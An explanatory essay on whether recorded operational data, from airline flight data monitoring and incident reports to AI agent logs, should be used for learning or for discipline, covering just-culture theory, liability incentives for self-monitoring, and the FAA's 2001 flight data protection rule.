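# Using recorded operational data for discipline versus for learning: from flight recorders to AI agent logs

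## One record, two uses: what the conflict is

An operational record is data that a device or person captures during work, such as an airliner's speed and pitch, a trucker's driving hours, or the commands an AI agent issues. Organisations study these records to find out what goes wrong and fix it. Employers, regulators and courts also use them to decide who was at fault. The two uses conflict because people who expect a record to count against them usually have some power over what goes into it, how long it survives, or whether anyone explains it. Airlines, pilots and regulators have argued over this for decades, and a single hard landing can illustrate the parts of the problem.

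On 18 July 2008 an Airbus A321 carrying 219 passengers from Ibiza landed firmly at Manchester and bounced. The co-pilot was flying, on his first day of training on passenger flights in an Airbus, and a training captain was talking him through the landing. According to *Airbus A321-211, G-DHJH* (2009), the report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), neither pilot thought the landing was "heavy". The captain consulted some of the airline's engineers, who had been on board as passengers. They told him he need do nothing if he did not think the landing was heavy and the cockpit printer had not produced a load report. There was no report, but only because this aircraft's system did not print them automatically. The crew filed nothing, and the aircraft flew twice more.

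Four days after the landing, engineers making an unrelated inspection found a crack in a landing gear support. They then checked the aircraft's computer and found the load report. The flight data put the touchdown at 2.66 g (2.66 times normal gravity) and 14 feet per second, which made it a "severe hard" landing. The airline should have inspected the aircraft before it flew again. Corrosion and metal fatigue had started the crack long before the landing, which had probably only hastened the final break.

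A trainer would want these data to correct the co-pilot's technique. After an earlier firm landing at Ibiza, both pilots had agreed that he flared (raised the nose to slow the descent just before touchdown) too late. The data showed that he had flared at about the right time but too gently, which calls for a different lesson. The trainer would also need the co-pilot's own account, which no sensor records. He said the captain's coaching had "confused" him, because the captain had told him to wait for a cue at 20 feet and he had learned in the simulator to begin at 30. The next day, with another captain and little coaching, he landed well.

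His employer would want to know whether the aircraft was sound, whether the pilot needed more practice and why nobody had reported the landing. It might also want grounds for discipline. A regulator would ask whether the pilots still deserved their licences and approvals, and may not accept the employer's answer. The Week's *DGCA takes action against senior Akasa Air pilot for lapses* (2025) describes such a disagreement. An Akasa Air pilot made a hard landing in March 2024, and the airline closed the matter with a counselling session. India's aviation regulator, the DGCA, found the landing in an audit that October. The audit may or may not have used flight data. In January 2025 the DGCA withdrew the pilot's approval to train others and ordered at least two hours of corrective work in a simulator.

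A court may need little more than one number from a flight recorder to decide a case. A passenger who flew from Vienna to St. Gallen/Altenrhein in 2014 sued the airline for €68,858 over a spinal injury that she attributed to a hard landing. The recorder had registered 1.8 g, below the manufacturer's limit of 2 g for that aircraft. In *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 12 May 2021* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice held that a landing within the aircraft's limits, flown according to procedure, was not an "accident" for which the airline was liable, so the recorded data helped the airline defend itself.

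The trainer's purpose is a learning use, which means finding and fixing hazards without penalising the people or firm recorded. A punitive use treats the record as grounds for discipline, fines, loss of a licence or legal liability. A use restriction is a legal or contractual rule that limits who may use a record and for what. For example, in its 2001 rule *Flight Operational Quality Assurance Program*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) bound itself not to use data from approved flight data programmes in enforcement actions, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

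Many such restrictions rest on the idea of a just culture, a policy of punishing gross negligence, deliberate violations and destructive acts but not honest mistakes. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) makes this policy law. It protects people for actions and decisions "commensurate with their experience and training", so a mistake may be excused in a co-pilot on his first day in the aircraft but not in an experienced captain.

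Extra training can be seen as either learning or discipline. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Flight Data Monitoring* (2013), a handbook for airlines, states that retraining a pilot after an event is a safety measure, not discipline. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), a North American union, counts "nonstandard training requirements" among the subtler forms of retaliation, along with refusing to promote a first officer to captain. Pilots decide whether to talk based on what they believe will happen to their careers, so that belief matters more than what the training is called.

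### Automatic records and voluntary reports

A flight recorder makes an automatic record, whether or not the crew want one. A voluntary report is an account of an error or hazard that a person chooses to give. The Manchester crew could not stop the recorder from capturing their landing, but they did leave it out of the technical log. The AAIB traced the omission to the missing printout and the engineers' advice, not to fear of punishment.

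Most safety systems need both. In a UK Civil Aviation Authority example of following up a hard landing, an analyst checks that the reading is real and compares it with earlier hard landings. Engineers inspect the structure and find no damage. Someone then interviews the crew, and the airline rewrites its briefing for that airfield. The recorder supplied the g value, but the new briefing depended on the interview, which could reveal whether weather, air traffic control instructions, a technical problem or a lapse played a part. Airlines call this routine analysis of data from ordinary flights "flight data monitoring", or FOQA in the United States. US programmes usually have a gatekeeper contact the crew. The gatekeeper is a trusted pilot and the only person who can link the data to a named crew.

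Data can mislead without context even when every reading is correct. ALPA gives the case of an airport where aircraft regularly descend faster than the published procedure allows because controllers keep ordering it. Pilots who fly there know this, but the software flags each flight, and an analyst might conclude that the pilots are careless. Readings can also be wrong. The British handbook describes accelerometers that stick and register 1.3 g in an aircraft standing still. Memory is not a safe substitute either. The captain at Manchester believed he had made no input on his sidestick during the landing, but the recorder showed he had moved it slightly.

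Regulators therefore try to obtain the explanation as well as the data. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's current guidance, *AMC1 ORO.AOC.130 Flight data monitoring*, makes every crew member responsible for reporting events and calls for a late report when monitoring reveals a significant event that nobody reported. Such a duty can get a form completed, but a candid account still depends on the person giving it. In the United States, a separate rule for voluntary reports, *14 C.F.R. § 91.25*, bars the FAA from using reports sent to NASA's aviation safety programme in enforcement actions, unless they concern accidents or crimes.

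### How people and firms respond to punishment

The most direct response is not to record. Before the 2001 rule, US airlines and pilot associations told the FAA they would stop taking part in voluntary flight data programmes unless it wrote protection into regulation. The threat did not cover legally required crash recorders. In Canada, the pilots of PAL Airlines asked for a contract clause barring the company from starting a monitoring programme until the two sides had agreed on its rules.

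A firm can also record less, or keep the record for less time. British operators set their own policies for destroying data, within legal limits, and the UK Civil Aviation Authority's handbook mentions three months as a possible retention period. An operator that kept data for one month instead of three would lose much of what a later claimant might ask for. This would be lawful as long as no law required it to keep the data and nobody was yet contemplating a lawsuit. Once someone is contemplating one, destroying relevant data may be contempt of court. But fear of liability can also be a reason to keep data. The handbook suggests that operators consider keeping it for their own defence, since a contract claim can arrive up to six years after the breach.

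People can falsify a record only if they can write or edit it. For example, a truck driver can enter driving hours as rest in a paper logbook.

Another response is for people to adjust their behaviour to whatever the device measures, which leaves the record accurate but misleading. Suppose an airline penalises any touchdown above a set g value. A pilot can avoid the penalty by holding the aircraft just above the runway until it settles, even when a firmer landing would be safer. According to the Airbus training manual, a prolonged float lengthens the landing and raises the risk of striking the tail. In the Altenrhein case, the Austrian supreme court noted that a hard landing is safer than one that is too soft at an airport among mountains.

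Finally, people can withhold explanations. ALPA writes that a vice president at PAL Aerospace, a sister company of PAL Airlines, authorised a pilot's dismissal on the basis of the pilot's own safety report. It says most PAL Airlines pilots do not routinely file reports because they fear the same treatment. Pilots who stay silent risk a fine or suspension from the Canadian regulator, which normally takes no action over mistakes that pilots report. ALPA was in contract negotiations with the airline when it wrote this, and it gives no count of reports before and after the dismissal. Its account is better evidence of what the pilots' side feared than of how much information the airline lost.

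Punishment is supposed to improve conduct. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, an industry and government group, quotes the American Law Institute's Model Penal Code's argument that the prospect of conviction gives people "an additional motive to take care before acting". For example, a captain who knows that the airline will look at the data may abandon a bad approach and try again instead of forcing the landing.

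These responses can look alike in the recorded data. Suppose an airline starts fining pilots for exceedances (flight values outside a preset limit), and recorded hard landings fall by half. The pilots may be flying better, they may be floating down the runway to soften the touchdown, or the airline may have quietly raised the limit. Nobody can tell which from the count alone, so the best evidence comes from places where someone could check the record against another source.

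### Who punishes, and who is punished

An employer can discipline or dismiss, a regulator can fine a firm or take away a licence, and a court can award damages or convict. A rule that restricts one of them often does not restrict the others. The FAA's 2001 rule restricts the FAA but does not stop an airline from disciplining a pilot over the same data, so pilots look to their contracts for that protection. The EU regulation does apply to employers. According to *Just Culture Body*, a page from Luxembourg's civil aviation authority (DAC), an employer may not sanction staff who report a safety event, or people named in the report, except for gross negligence or deliberate breach of the rules.

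In Britain, employers, the regulator and the courts can all use recorded flight data in some circumstances. The UK Civil Aviation Authority has told employers to avoid discipline over flight data except in cases of flagrant gross negligence. It reserves the right to use the data itself to suspend a licence, for instance while a pilot retrains. Police and litigants can obtain the data by court order, and a court can make an airline name crew members whose identities the airline had removed. The authority says it has seen no recognisable rise in litigation since routine collection began, and that the data are more likely to support pilots than to harm them. The authority promotes these programmes, which is a reason to discount its reassurance somewhat, but the Altenrhein judgment is at least one case in which data helped clear the party sued.

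It also matters whether the penalty falls on a worker or on the firm, because they control different things and have different interests. In the months around the Akasa pilot's case, the DGCA fined the airline 3 million rupees over crew training and suspended two of its directors. A pilot can keep quiet, while an airline decides how much to record beyond the legal minimum, how long to keep it and who studies it. A firm may welcome a record that attributes an error to an employee but fear one that shows the firm had warning. The AAIB's *Boeing 767-324, G-OOBK* (2012) concerns an airliner damaged in a heavy landing at Bristol, on a runway where flight data monitoring had failed to identify a high rate of hard landings. The British handbook cautions that an operator might be liable for an accident it could have foreseen by analysing data it already held.

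### The log of an AI agent

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and carries them out with software tools, for example to search a database or change a server setting. An agent log records the agent's inputs, actions and tool calls, along with human approvals and interventions. Microsoft Azure's *Audit Agent Actions* describes nine types of event, from the user's message to the agent's response, and says a log should show whether the agent acted on its own or waited for approval. *Monitor AI agent and guardrail activity with execution logs*, from the software company Celigo, lists the details logged for a single run: what triggered it and when, which model it used, a summary of each tool's input and output, and whether the call succeeded. *AGENTOPS05-BP03 Implement structured logging and comprehensive audit trails*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS,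 recommends logs that nobody can alter without leaving traces, and retention periods that weigh compliance against storage costs.

Such a log is an automatic record with the same gap as the flight data from Manchester. It can show that a supervisor approved a risky step, but only the supervisor can explain whether they read the request, understood it or were clearing a queue of two hundred. The operator (the firm that runs the agents) also has more control over the recorder than a pilot has, since it can often choose what to log and how long to keep it. If regulators, courts or employers began to penalise poor supervision based on these logs, would operators supervise better, or would they log less and distort what they log? Which rules could limit the damage? Airlines, trucking firms and hospitals have already faced versions of both questions.

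## The arguments for limiting punishment and the arguments against

The argument for limiting punishment starts from the need for candid reports. The psychologist James Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, argued that organisations with few accidents stay wary mainly by collecting data on errors and near misses. Often only the person who made an error knows about it. That person may keep quiet because a report takes time to write, managers may ignore it, and it may get the writer or a colleague into trouble.

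Reason drew five conditions for good reporting from successful schemes at NASA and British Airways. Staff need as much protection from discipline as practicable, their names should be kept confidential, and whoever collects the reports should have no power to punish. Staff should also get quick, useful feedback, and the form should be easy to fill in. A firm that stops punishing people but never acts on their reports may still receive few of them.

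Reason argued against a general amnesty because some unsafe acts, such as sabotage, drug use and reckless rule-breaking, deserve severe penalties, and staff who see habitual rule-benders go unpunished lose faith in the whole system. But Reason thought that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts were blameless, and later wrote in a foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network guide that aviation organisations judged only about 10% of the actions behind bad events culpable. If that is roughly right, an employer can promise not to punish most errors while giving up very little justified punishment. Both figures are loose estimates that depend on who did the judging.

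Reports increased under both schemes. NASA's scheme received about 400 a month in its early days and more than 2,000 a month by the mid-1990s. At British Airways, reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, while the number rated severe or high risk fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. Neither set of figures has a comparison group, and British Airways rated the risks itself.

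There is more direct evidence that punishment can reduce what people disclose. In *Just culture*, Sidney Dekker (2008) cites a 50% drop in incident reports after Dutch prosecutors took air traffic controllers to court over a near miss. He also describes how, after a 1995 crash in New Zealand killed four people, prosecutors charged the surviving pilots with manslaughter and won access to the cockpit voice recording. Other pilots soon began disabling the voice recorders on their own flights. Nobody seems to have counted how many did so, but the episode shows that people can also interfere with an automatic record.

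Protecting people who report gives an organisation information, but the organisation still has to use it. More reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. Reason describes a Swedish study of workplace accidents in which a new reporting scheme brought in more suggestions from staff but did not significantly reduce the accident rate. In a follow-up, workers also learned to recognise and interpret critical incidents, and injuries became 56% less severe, though no less frequent.

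### One mislabelled tube under three schemes

Everyone in this debate would punish some acts, so they need a way to decide which ones. David Marx (2001), in *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”*, a guide for US hospital executives, describes a case that can be used to compare the main schemes. A new phlebotomist (a technician who draws blood) took samples from Ms Jones early one morning, after checking her armband. She knew that the hospital required her to label the tubes at the bedside, but the bright lights were annoying the patient, so she turned them off and labelled the tubes at the nurses' station. A nurse put down an unlabelled tube of blood nearby. The phlebotomist thought it was one of hers that had rolled away, and labelled it with Ms Jones's details. The hospital used that tube to match blood for Ms Jones, who then had a moderately severe transfusion reaction.

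Marx, an engineer with a law degree, sorts conduct under four overlapping labels:

- Human error means doing something other than what one should have done, and so inadvertently causing or risking harm.
- Negligence means failing to take the care that others could reasonably expect.
- Recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk.
- An intentional rule violation means knowingly breaking a rule, whether or not the person sees any danger in it.

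Marx judges that the phlebotomist's conduct fits every label except recklessness. She broke the rule on purpose but did not think that doing so was dangerous.

Whether she keeps her job then depends on where her employer sets the threshold for discipline. Marx reprints a US airline's policy of dismissing anyone whose negligence causes a mishap, under which she would lose her job. She would keep it under another airline's policy, which exempts anyone who reports properly from discipline unless they intended harm or were reckless. Marx prefers the second policy for a practical reason. If she had expected discipline for a deliberate violation, she might have said that she followed the procedure and didn't know how the mix-up happened. The hospital would then not have learned that staff label tubes away from the bedside to spare patients the light, a problem it might fix by printing labels at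 the bedside.

Marx later simplified the scheme. In *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), an interview on the US government patient-safety website PSNet, he distinguishes human error, at-risk behaviour and recklessness. At-risk behaviour means taking a shortcut that raises the risk, usually believing it is the right thing to do. Labelling the tubes at the nurses' station would count as at-risk behaviour, and picking up the wrong tube as human error. Marx recommends coaching and better system design to address shortcuts, and punishment for recklessness.

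Reason's decision tree is harsher on the phlebotomist. Its first questions are whether she intended the harm (no), had taken an unauthorised substance (no), and knowingly violated a safe procedure (yes). The next is whether the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct. If it was, her act is classed as a "possible reckless violation", a grey area where Reason asks for careful judgement. If the rule was unworkable in a dark ward full of sleeping patients, the hospital's system induced the violation.

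Reason also uses a substitution test, which he credits to Neil Johnston. Investigators ask whether another person with similar qualifications and experience, in the same position and seeing events as they unfolded, would probably have acted in the same way. They can also ask the phlebotomist's colleagues whether they could be sure of not making the same mistake. If other new phlebotomists say they would also have turned off the light and walked to the station, blaming her achieves little and hides the weakness in the system. The test is flawed, however, because a whole department can share a dangerous habit, and everyone in it would then pass.

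Dekker argues that no such scheme can find the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Each question in Reason's tree requires another judgement, such as what counts as a workable procedure, and someone has to decide. Dekker also argues that people assign culpability to an act afterwards, in the language of their own trade, and that it is not a property of the act itself. A prosecutor may see the mislabelled tube as a crime, while a teacher may see a gap in training and an engineer a badly placed label printer. Marx's labels and Reason's tree lead to different answers about whether the phlebotomist might have been reckless, which supports Dekker's point.

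Dekker therefore thinks the important question is who draws the line, and all the candidates have drawbacks. Courts may not understand the work. A prosecutor based inside the regulator may understand it but may want to play down the regulator's own part in the event. A professional board may sacrifice one member to keep outsiders away. Dekker suggests that a safety department should handle the case first, rather than the person's own manager, and that colleagues who do the same job should help decide it. They would still need a standard, since a panel of phlebotomists would have to ask whether their colleague took a risk that she should have recognised.

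### Objections and replies

Critics of just culture argue that it gives too little weight to the people who were hurt. In 1996 oxygen generators in the hold of a ValuJet airliner caught fire and 110 people died. An editor at *Aviation Week and Space Technology* defended the criminal charges that followed, arguing that "there has to be some fear" of prosecution for work badly done. Marx replies that victims can be compensated without punishing anyone. In New Zealand the government compensates injured patients, and the criminal law deals with reckless providers. Dekker adds that people can answer for an error by explaining it and helping to prevent another.

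These replies deal with money and prevention, but some victims also want a wrongdoer punished, and many want to know what happened. Dekker concedes that protecting reports can keep information from patients and families who aren't seeking revenge. A rule could let a family read a record while barring an employer or regulator from punishing anyone over it. But the family could then describe the record to a lawyer or a newspaper, so staff may not feel much safer.

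Protection can also shelter bad managers if it covers the firm's record of ignored warnings as well as the worker's errors. But punishing workers can shelter managers too. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Sidney Dekker, MA, MSc, PhD* (2013), Dekker says that managers who discipline someone for not washing their hands can avoid asking about workload or where the basins are. He would punish only after ruling out every reasonable system explanation. The interviewer, Robert Wachter, asks whether that lets a doctor refuse to wash because the soap is the wrong colour. His challenge is fair because a determined advocate can nearly always find another fault in the system.

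Just-culture procedures can also favour whoever runs them. Dekker cites research by Terry von Thaden in US hospitals, in which doctors typically thought the outcomes were just, while nurses typically thought they were unjust. *Perceptions of Just Culture Between Pilots and Managers*, based on interviews and surveys at several airlines, likewise found that pilots and managers differed on culpability and on the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. These findings do not establish which group was right, but such perceptions affect who reports.

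The objection that limiting punishment weakens deterrence is harder to answer. Dekker writes that threats of prosecution deter people from reporting errors, not from making them. That is plausible for slips, which nobody chooses, but much less plausible for shortcuts, because people who choose to break a rule can take a penalty into account. Marx reports that at one US airline more than half of the maintenance mishaps involved a knowing violation of company policy. This is hard to reconcile with Reason's 90% unless most of the violations were local habits that a competent colleague would have shared. Marx says that most of them were, and that the workers did not realise how much risk the habits added.

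Marx accepts that punishment can deter people who consciously disregard a risk. In Reason's summary of the psychology, however, prompt rewards change behaviour, prompt punishment has doubtful effects, and delayed punishment tends to breed resentment. Discipline after an investigation is nearly always delayed. Still, an employer who never enforces a rule teaches people to ignore it. Marx puts doctors' compliance with hand-hygiene standards on ward rounds at close to 50%, in hospitals that would never tolerate a surgeon who skipped scrubbing in. He expects staff to drift back to their old habits if a hospital calls a practice reckless but does nothing about it.

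Punishing violations costs an employer less information when a device has already recorded them than when it must rely on the phlebotomist's own account.

Under every scheme, knowing the outcome makes it harder to judge blame fairly. Until shortly before Marx wrote, one Texas hospital gave nurses points for medication errors, and a nurse with more than 55 points could be dismissed. The outcome alone added 5 points if nobody was harmed and 70 if the patient died. Marx calculates that an intoxicated nurse who was lucky might score between 10 and 20, and a well-meaning nurse whose patient died might score in the 80s or 90s. Psychologists use the term severity bias for the tendency to find people more blameworthy when the result is worse.

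Marx's answer is to judge the choice and ignore the result. In another of Marx's cases, a technologist who disliked her supervisor skipped a second check on a unit of blood and forged a colleague's initials. The blood was correct and nobody was harmed, but Marx classes her conduct as reckless. An employer could go further and have a panel judge the choice before the panel learns the outcome. That would help in a single case but would not change which cases reach the panel, because organisations investigate disasters more readily than lucky escapes.

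### Why a firm might prefer not to know

American law usually makes a firm liable for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work, even when they break company policy. Jennifer Arlen showed in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994) that heavier penalties can lead firms to monitor their employees less. Monitoring deters some wrongdoing, but it also turns up evidence of the wrongdoing that still occurs, which exposes the firm to penalties. Heavier penalties reduce monitoring when the second effect is larger.

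*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) distinguishes preventive measures from policing measures. Preventive measures, such as better locks, make misconduct harder or less rewarding without changing the chance that the authorities punish the firm. Policing measures, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, raise that chance. Liability therefore encourages firms to invest in prevention but may discourage them from policing themselves. Keeping an operational record is mostly a policing measure.

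The risk of a fine can discourage a firm from keeping records. Suppose that a detailed record is worth 10 to a firm because it helps fix faults. There is a 5% chance that the record will expose a fault that would otherwise never be found, and for which the regulator would fine the firm 400. The expected fine is 5% of 400, or 20. Recording would leave the firm 10 worse off on average, so it does not record. Any one of three changes to the rules would reverse that choice.

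| Rule | Net value of recording | Net value of not recording | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine of 400 | 10 − 20 = −10 | 0 | Does not record |
| Fine of 100 if the firm reports the fault itself | 10 − 5 = 5 | 0 | Records |
| Regulator may not use the record to impose a fine | 10 − 0 = 10 | 0 | Records |
| Fine of 400, plus an expected penalty of 15 for a missing record | 10 − 20 = −10 | −15 | Records |

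#### A lower fine for reporting

Recording is worthwhile if the fine for a self-reported fault is below 200, because 5% of 200 is 10. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, 1994) sets out the general case for lower fines for self-reporting. Suppose a regulator catches one violation in ten and fines it 1,000. A firm that knows it has broken the rule faces an expected fine of 100, so it will confess if the fine for confessing is 99. Breaking the rule still costs the firm almost as much, so the deterrent is nearly unchanged, and the regulator saves the cost of investigating firms that confess.

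A discount for reporting only works if the firm expects silence to cost more. Suppose the firm in the table has kept the record, found a fault and thinks it has an 80% chance of hiding it. Staying silent then carries an expected fine of 80, while reporting costs 100, so the firm will not report the fault.

Kaplow and Shavell's argument also concerns violators who know what they have done, but a firm that keeps no records may not know. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000) address this problem in *Environmental Self-Auditing*. Many firms audit their own compliance with environmental rules, but commentators suspect that they do so too rarely for fear that regulators will use the results against them. The law has to give firms a reason both to look for harm and to correct it. Pfaff and Sanchirico show that basing fines partly on how much effort a firm put into investigating can do both. For example, a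 firm that searched properly and found a leak would pay less than one that never looked. The regulator must be able to tell a real search from a token one, and it still needs to inspect firms that report nothing.

#### A use restriction

A complete and credible use restriction removes the expected fine. But firms may doubt that the restriction will last, because a court might override it or a later government might repeal it. In the example, the firm will record only if it thinks the restriction is more likely than not to hold. At even odds, the expected fine is 10, which equals the value of the record.

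US states tried such restrictions for environmental audits. By the end of 1996, at least 18 of them had given firms some form of privilege over audit reports, according to Arlen and Kraakman. Some also offered immunity for violations that a firm found, disclosed and corrected. Environmental groups objected that many of these protections let polluters escape punishment and forced the government to inspect more, according to *Statutory Rewards to Environmental Self-Auditing*. There is some evidence that US firms that disclose their own violations comply better afterwards. But those firms chose to disclose and may have been improving already, so this is weak evidence of how a privilege would affect other firms.

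Arlen and Kraakman criticised both the audit privileges and the federal sentencing guidelines, which reduced penalties for firms with compliance programmes. They favoured high penalties, reduced substantially for firms that monitor, investigate and report. Even a firm that did all three would pay the harm divided by the probability of detection. If a violation causes harm of 50 and regulators detect one in four, the reduced penalty is 200, so on average the firm pays for the harm it causes. Without this penalty, a firm that ran a dangerous business carefully could still do too much of it.

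#### A penalty for missing records

In the example, the regulator could inspect one firm in ten and fine those without records 150, for an expected penalty of 15. Any expected penalty above 10 is enough to make the firm record. But the firm still loses 10 by recording, and does so only to avoid the larger penalty. It wants to satisfy the inspector and has no new reason to study what it has recorded.

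The firm may also falsify the record. Suppose a false record costs 3 to make, has no safety value and exposes nothing. An honest record leaves the firm 10 worse off and a false one only 3 worse off, so the firm will falsify unless the expected penalty is more than 7. A mandate therefore depends on someone being able to detect false or incomplete records. Under the other two rules, the firm gains from recording honestly, so it does not have this reason to falsify.

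#### What the example leaves out

The table also leaves out any harm the fine was preventing. Under the strict terms of the example, the fine prevented none. Firms record nothing, so no fault comes to light and no firm pays the fine, which means it has no deterrent effect. A fine of 100 that firms actually pay would deter more.

Outside the example, many faults come to light on their own, because a machine breaks or a customer is hurt. Suppose that every fault is eventually discovered, and that better maintenance would cost the firm 12 and cut the chance of a fault from 5% to 1%. With a fine of 400, maintenance saves 16 in expected fines, so the firm pays for it. If the firm can report any fault and pay only 100, maintenance saves 4, so the firm skips it. If each fault does 500 of harm to other people, the reduced fine adds 20 of expected harm, twice the 10 that the record is worth to the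 firm. However, that 10 leaves out anything that other firms could learn from the record.

Limiting punishment therefore does little to weaken deterrence where the record is the only way to find faults, but it can weaken deterrence a great deal where accidents or inspectors would have exposed them anyway.

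## US airline flight data: protection by law and by contract

Routine flight data can reveal faults that nobody would otherwise find. If an airliner descends too fast and then lands normally, the data may be the only record of the fast descent. US pilots have long had to report flying faster than the limit for a given flap setting. In the late 1990s the FAA learned from flight data that this happened more often than anyone had realised, partly because crews busy with the approach could miss a brief breach.

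Pilots whose flight data suggest a mistake rely on a 2001 FAA rule for protection from action by the agency, and on agreements with their airlines for protection from company discipline.

### One exceedance, from recorder to closure

Suppose an airliner nearing the runway descends at 1,400 feet per minute, when its airline's limit is 1,000. The FAA's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), which the agency still lists as active guidance for airlines, describes what should happen next.

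Sensors around the aircraft send data to a quick access recorder, which is built for easy downloading and can store more than 2,000 kinds of measurement. Mechanics collect its memory card during scheduled maintenance, every 3 to 20 days, unless the aircraft sends the data wirelessly. At the airline's flight safety office, software compares the measurements with the airline's limits, flags the descent, and hides any details that could show who was flying.

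An analyst then checks whether the event is real. A sensor may have failed, or the reading may be correct but the alarm mistaken. For instance, an aircraft can seem to have strayed from the radio beam guiding it to one runway when the pilots have switched to a parallel runway.

Next, a monitoring team of airline staff and pilots' representatives decides how serious the event is. Airlines set several levels of severity. In the FAA's example, a bank of 45 degrees might only go into the statistics, while a bank of 60 degrees might prompt a call to the crew.

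The team needs the gatekeeper's consent to ask this crew why they descended so fast. The gatekeeper is typically a working captain chosen by the pilots' union, and can look up the crew's names only for a limited time. The call may come weeks after the flight, and the crew may barely remember an approach that ended normally. If they do, they may explain that a controller kept them high until late, which left them too little distance to descend more slowly. The gatekeeper passes this explanation on to the team without naming the crew.

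The team can then look for the same event on other flights. If many crews descend too fast at that airport, the airline can warn its pilots, change their training or ask for a different approach procedure. If only this crew descended too fast, extra training may be enough. The airline tells the FAA what it did, the team closes the event, and analysts watch later flights to see whether the fix worked.

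Between 1995 and 2000 the FAA tried out such programmes with four major airlines. The data showed that steep, unstable approaches clustered at particular airports. These approaches became less frequent after the airlines told their pilots about them, and the FAA changed the approach procedures at one airport. One airline also found that the engines on one type of aircraft kept running too hot because the automatic throttle did not meet the manufacturer's specification, a fault that disciplining pilots would not have fixed.

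### The making of the 2001 rule

The head of the FAA had offered protection from enforcement over flight data in a letter, which a later head could have withdrawn. At a safety conference in December 1995, the industry asked the FAA to put that promise into regulation, and the agency agreed to start work on a rule. According to AVweb's *FOQA*, a legal article written before the draft rule appeared, the agency promised a proposal by December 1997 and missed that date. The FAA's lawyers had asked whether it could lawfully ignore evidence of violations.

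In a law enacted in April 2000, Congress told the FAA to propose protection for airlines and their employees over violations that voluntary programmes revealed, except for criminal or deliberate acts.

The draft that the FAA published that July offered less protection. It barred the agency from using flight data for "punitive" action, meaning a fine or a suspension for a fixed period, but not for "remedial" action, which covered all other enforcement, such as grounding an unsafe aircraft or revoking the licence of an unqualified pilot. The FAA argued that it could not give up in advance its power to stop unsafe flying, although nothing in its trial would have called for remedial action.

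This distinction makes sense for a regulator but would do little to reassure a pilot. Under the draft, the FAA could have used flight data to end a pilot's career but not to suspend the pilot for 30 days.

Other parts of the government worried instead that the draft would weaken deterrence, so the FAA asked the public whether it should keep the power to use the data for punishment as well.

It received six written comments, one of them a joint submission from six airline, manufacturer and pilot groups. Most commenters criticised the remedial clause, which they said "utterly destroys the spirit, intent, and operational effectiveness" of any programme. One noted that existing rules already barred the use of cockpit voice recordings to impose fines or take action against licences. Airlines and pilot associations had also warned that they would not stay in voluntary programmes without full protection.

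The FAA's final rule of October 2001, 14 CFR 13.401, dropped the distinction and barred the agency from using the data for either kind of action against airlines or their employees, except in cases of criminal or deliberate acts. The FAA insisted only that it must have approved the programme.

The FAA gave up using data that might show a pilot to be unfit to fly, and left the airline to act on them. The agency probably lost little by this, since most of the data would not exist without the programmes and the FAA does not routinely see records of individual flights.

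The rule does not define "deliberate". A pilot who knowingly descends too fast to make up time has broken a rule on purpose, much as the phlebotomist did when she labelled her tubes away from the bedside. Read literally, the rule would protect neither of them, even if both thought their shortcuts were harmless.

AVweb's article also raised the concern that a ban on using the data against pilots might stop accused pilots from using the data in their own defence. The final text restricts only the FAA, so it contains no such ban, but a pilot would still have to get the data from the airline.

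### What the FAA gets in return

To get this protection, an airline must submit a plan for the FAA's approval and follow it. The plan sets out which data the airline will collect, how it will analyse them and how it will correct the problems it finds. The airline must also send the FAA aggregate data and report each corrective action. An airline may run a programme without approval, but it will not have the rule's protection.

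Aggregate data might be the average of the highest descent rates below 2,000 feet for each airport and aircraft type. Under the 2004 guidance, airlines brief the FAA on such trends at least once a quarter, normally on their own premises and without handing over files.

The FAA can use these trends to decide where to send its inspectors, and it said in 2001 that it fully expected to. If an airline's figures show steep descents at one airport, an inspector can go there and watch approaches. If the inspector sees a crew break a rule, the FAA can penalise the crew or the airline, because its evidence comes from the inspector and not from the flight data.

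Sharing trends therefore carries some risk for the airline. In the earlier example, a record was worth 10 to a firm and the fine for a fault was 400. If sharing trends raises the chance that inspectors will find the fault by 2 percentage points, the expected fine rises by 8, and the firm still gains by keeping the record. At 3 points, the expected fine rises by 12, and the firm would be better off without the record. The FAA predicted that such cases would be extremely rare, because airlines willing to pay for a programme tend to fix the problems they find. An airline can also lower the risk by fixing the problem before an inspector arrives.

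The FAA can withdraw its approval of an airline's programme if the airline fails to make a correction that the data show is necessary, lets a pattern of violations continue after a warning, or commits wilful misconduct. The airline may continue the programme, but the rule no longer protects data it collects after the withdrawal. Data collected earlier stay protected, so the FAA cannot find something damaging in them, withdraw approval and then prosecute over it.

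This threat answers part of the objection that protection shelters bad managers, because an airline cannot keep its immunity if it collects warnings and ignores them indefinitely. But the same rule protects employees, so withdrawal would also expose pilots who had no say in what management did.

### Keeping the data from the public

Under US freedom of information law, anyone can request records that a federal agency holds. Airlines feared that data they gave to the FAA would reach newspapers or lawyers suing them. In 1996 Congress allowed the agency to withhold safety information that companies had volunteered, if releasing it would discourage them from volunteering more. The FAA set out the procedure in a regulation, Part 193, in June 2001, and cited flight data programmes as an example of what the rule could cover.

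Part 193 did not cover these programmes until the FAA issued a further order in 2003. The current version, *Designation of Flight Operational Quality Assurance Information as Protected from Public Disclosure* (2022), protects data from single flights, an airline's aggregate data, the names of pilots, and the corrective actions an airline reports. The FAA may still publish summaries that identify no airline or pilot, for instance to explain a new regulation or warn others of a hazard. It may also release data to support a case over criminal or deliberate acts.

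Before the order, airlines with approved programmes had not let even aggregate data leave their premises. The FAA acknowledged that the airlines also feared an FAA employee might improperly release protected data, and said it would have to earn their trust step by step.

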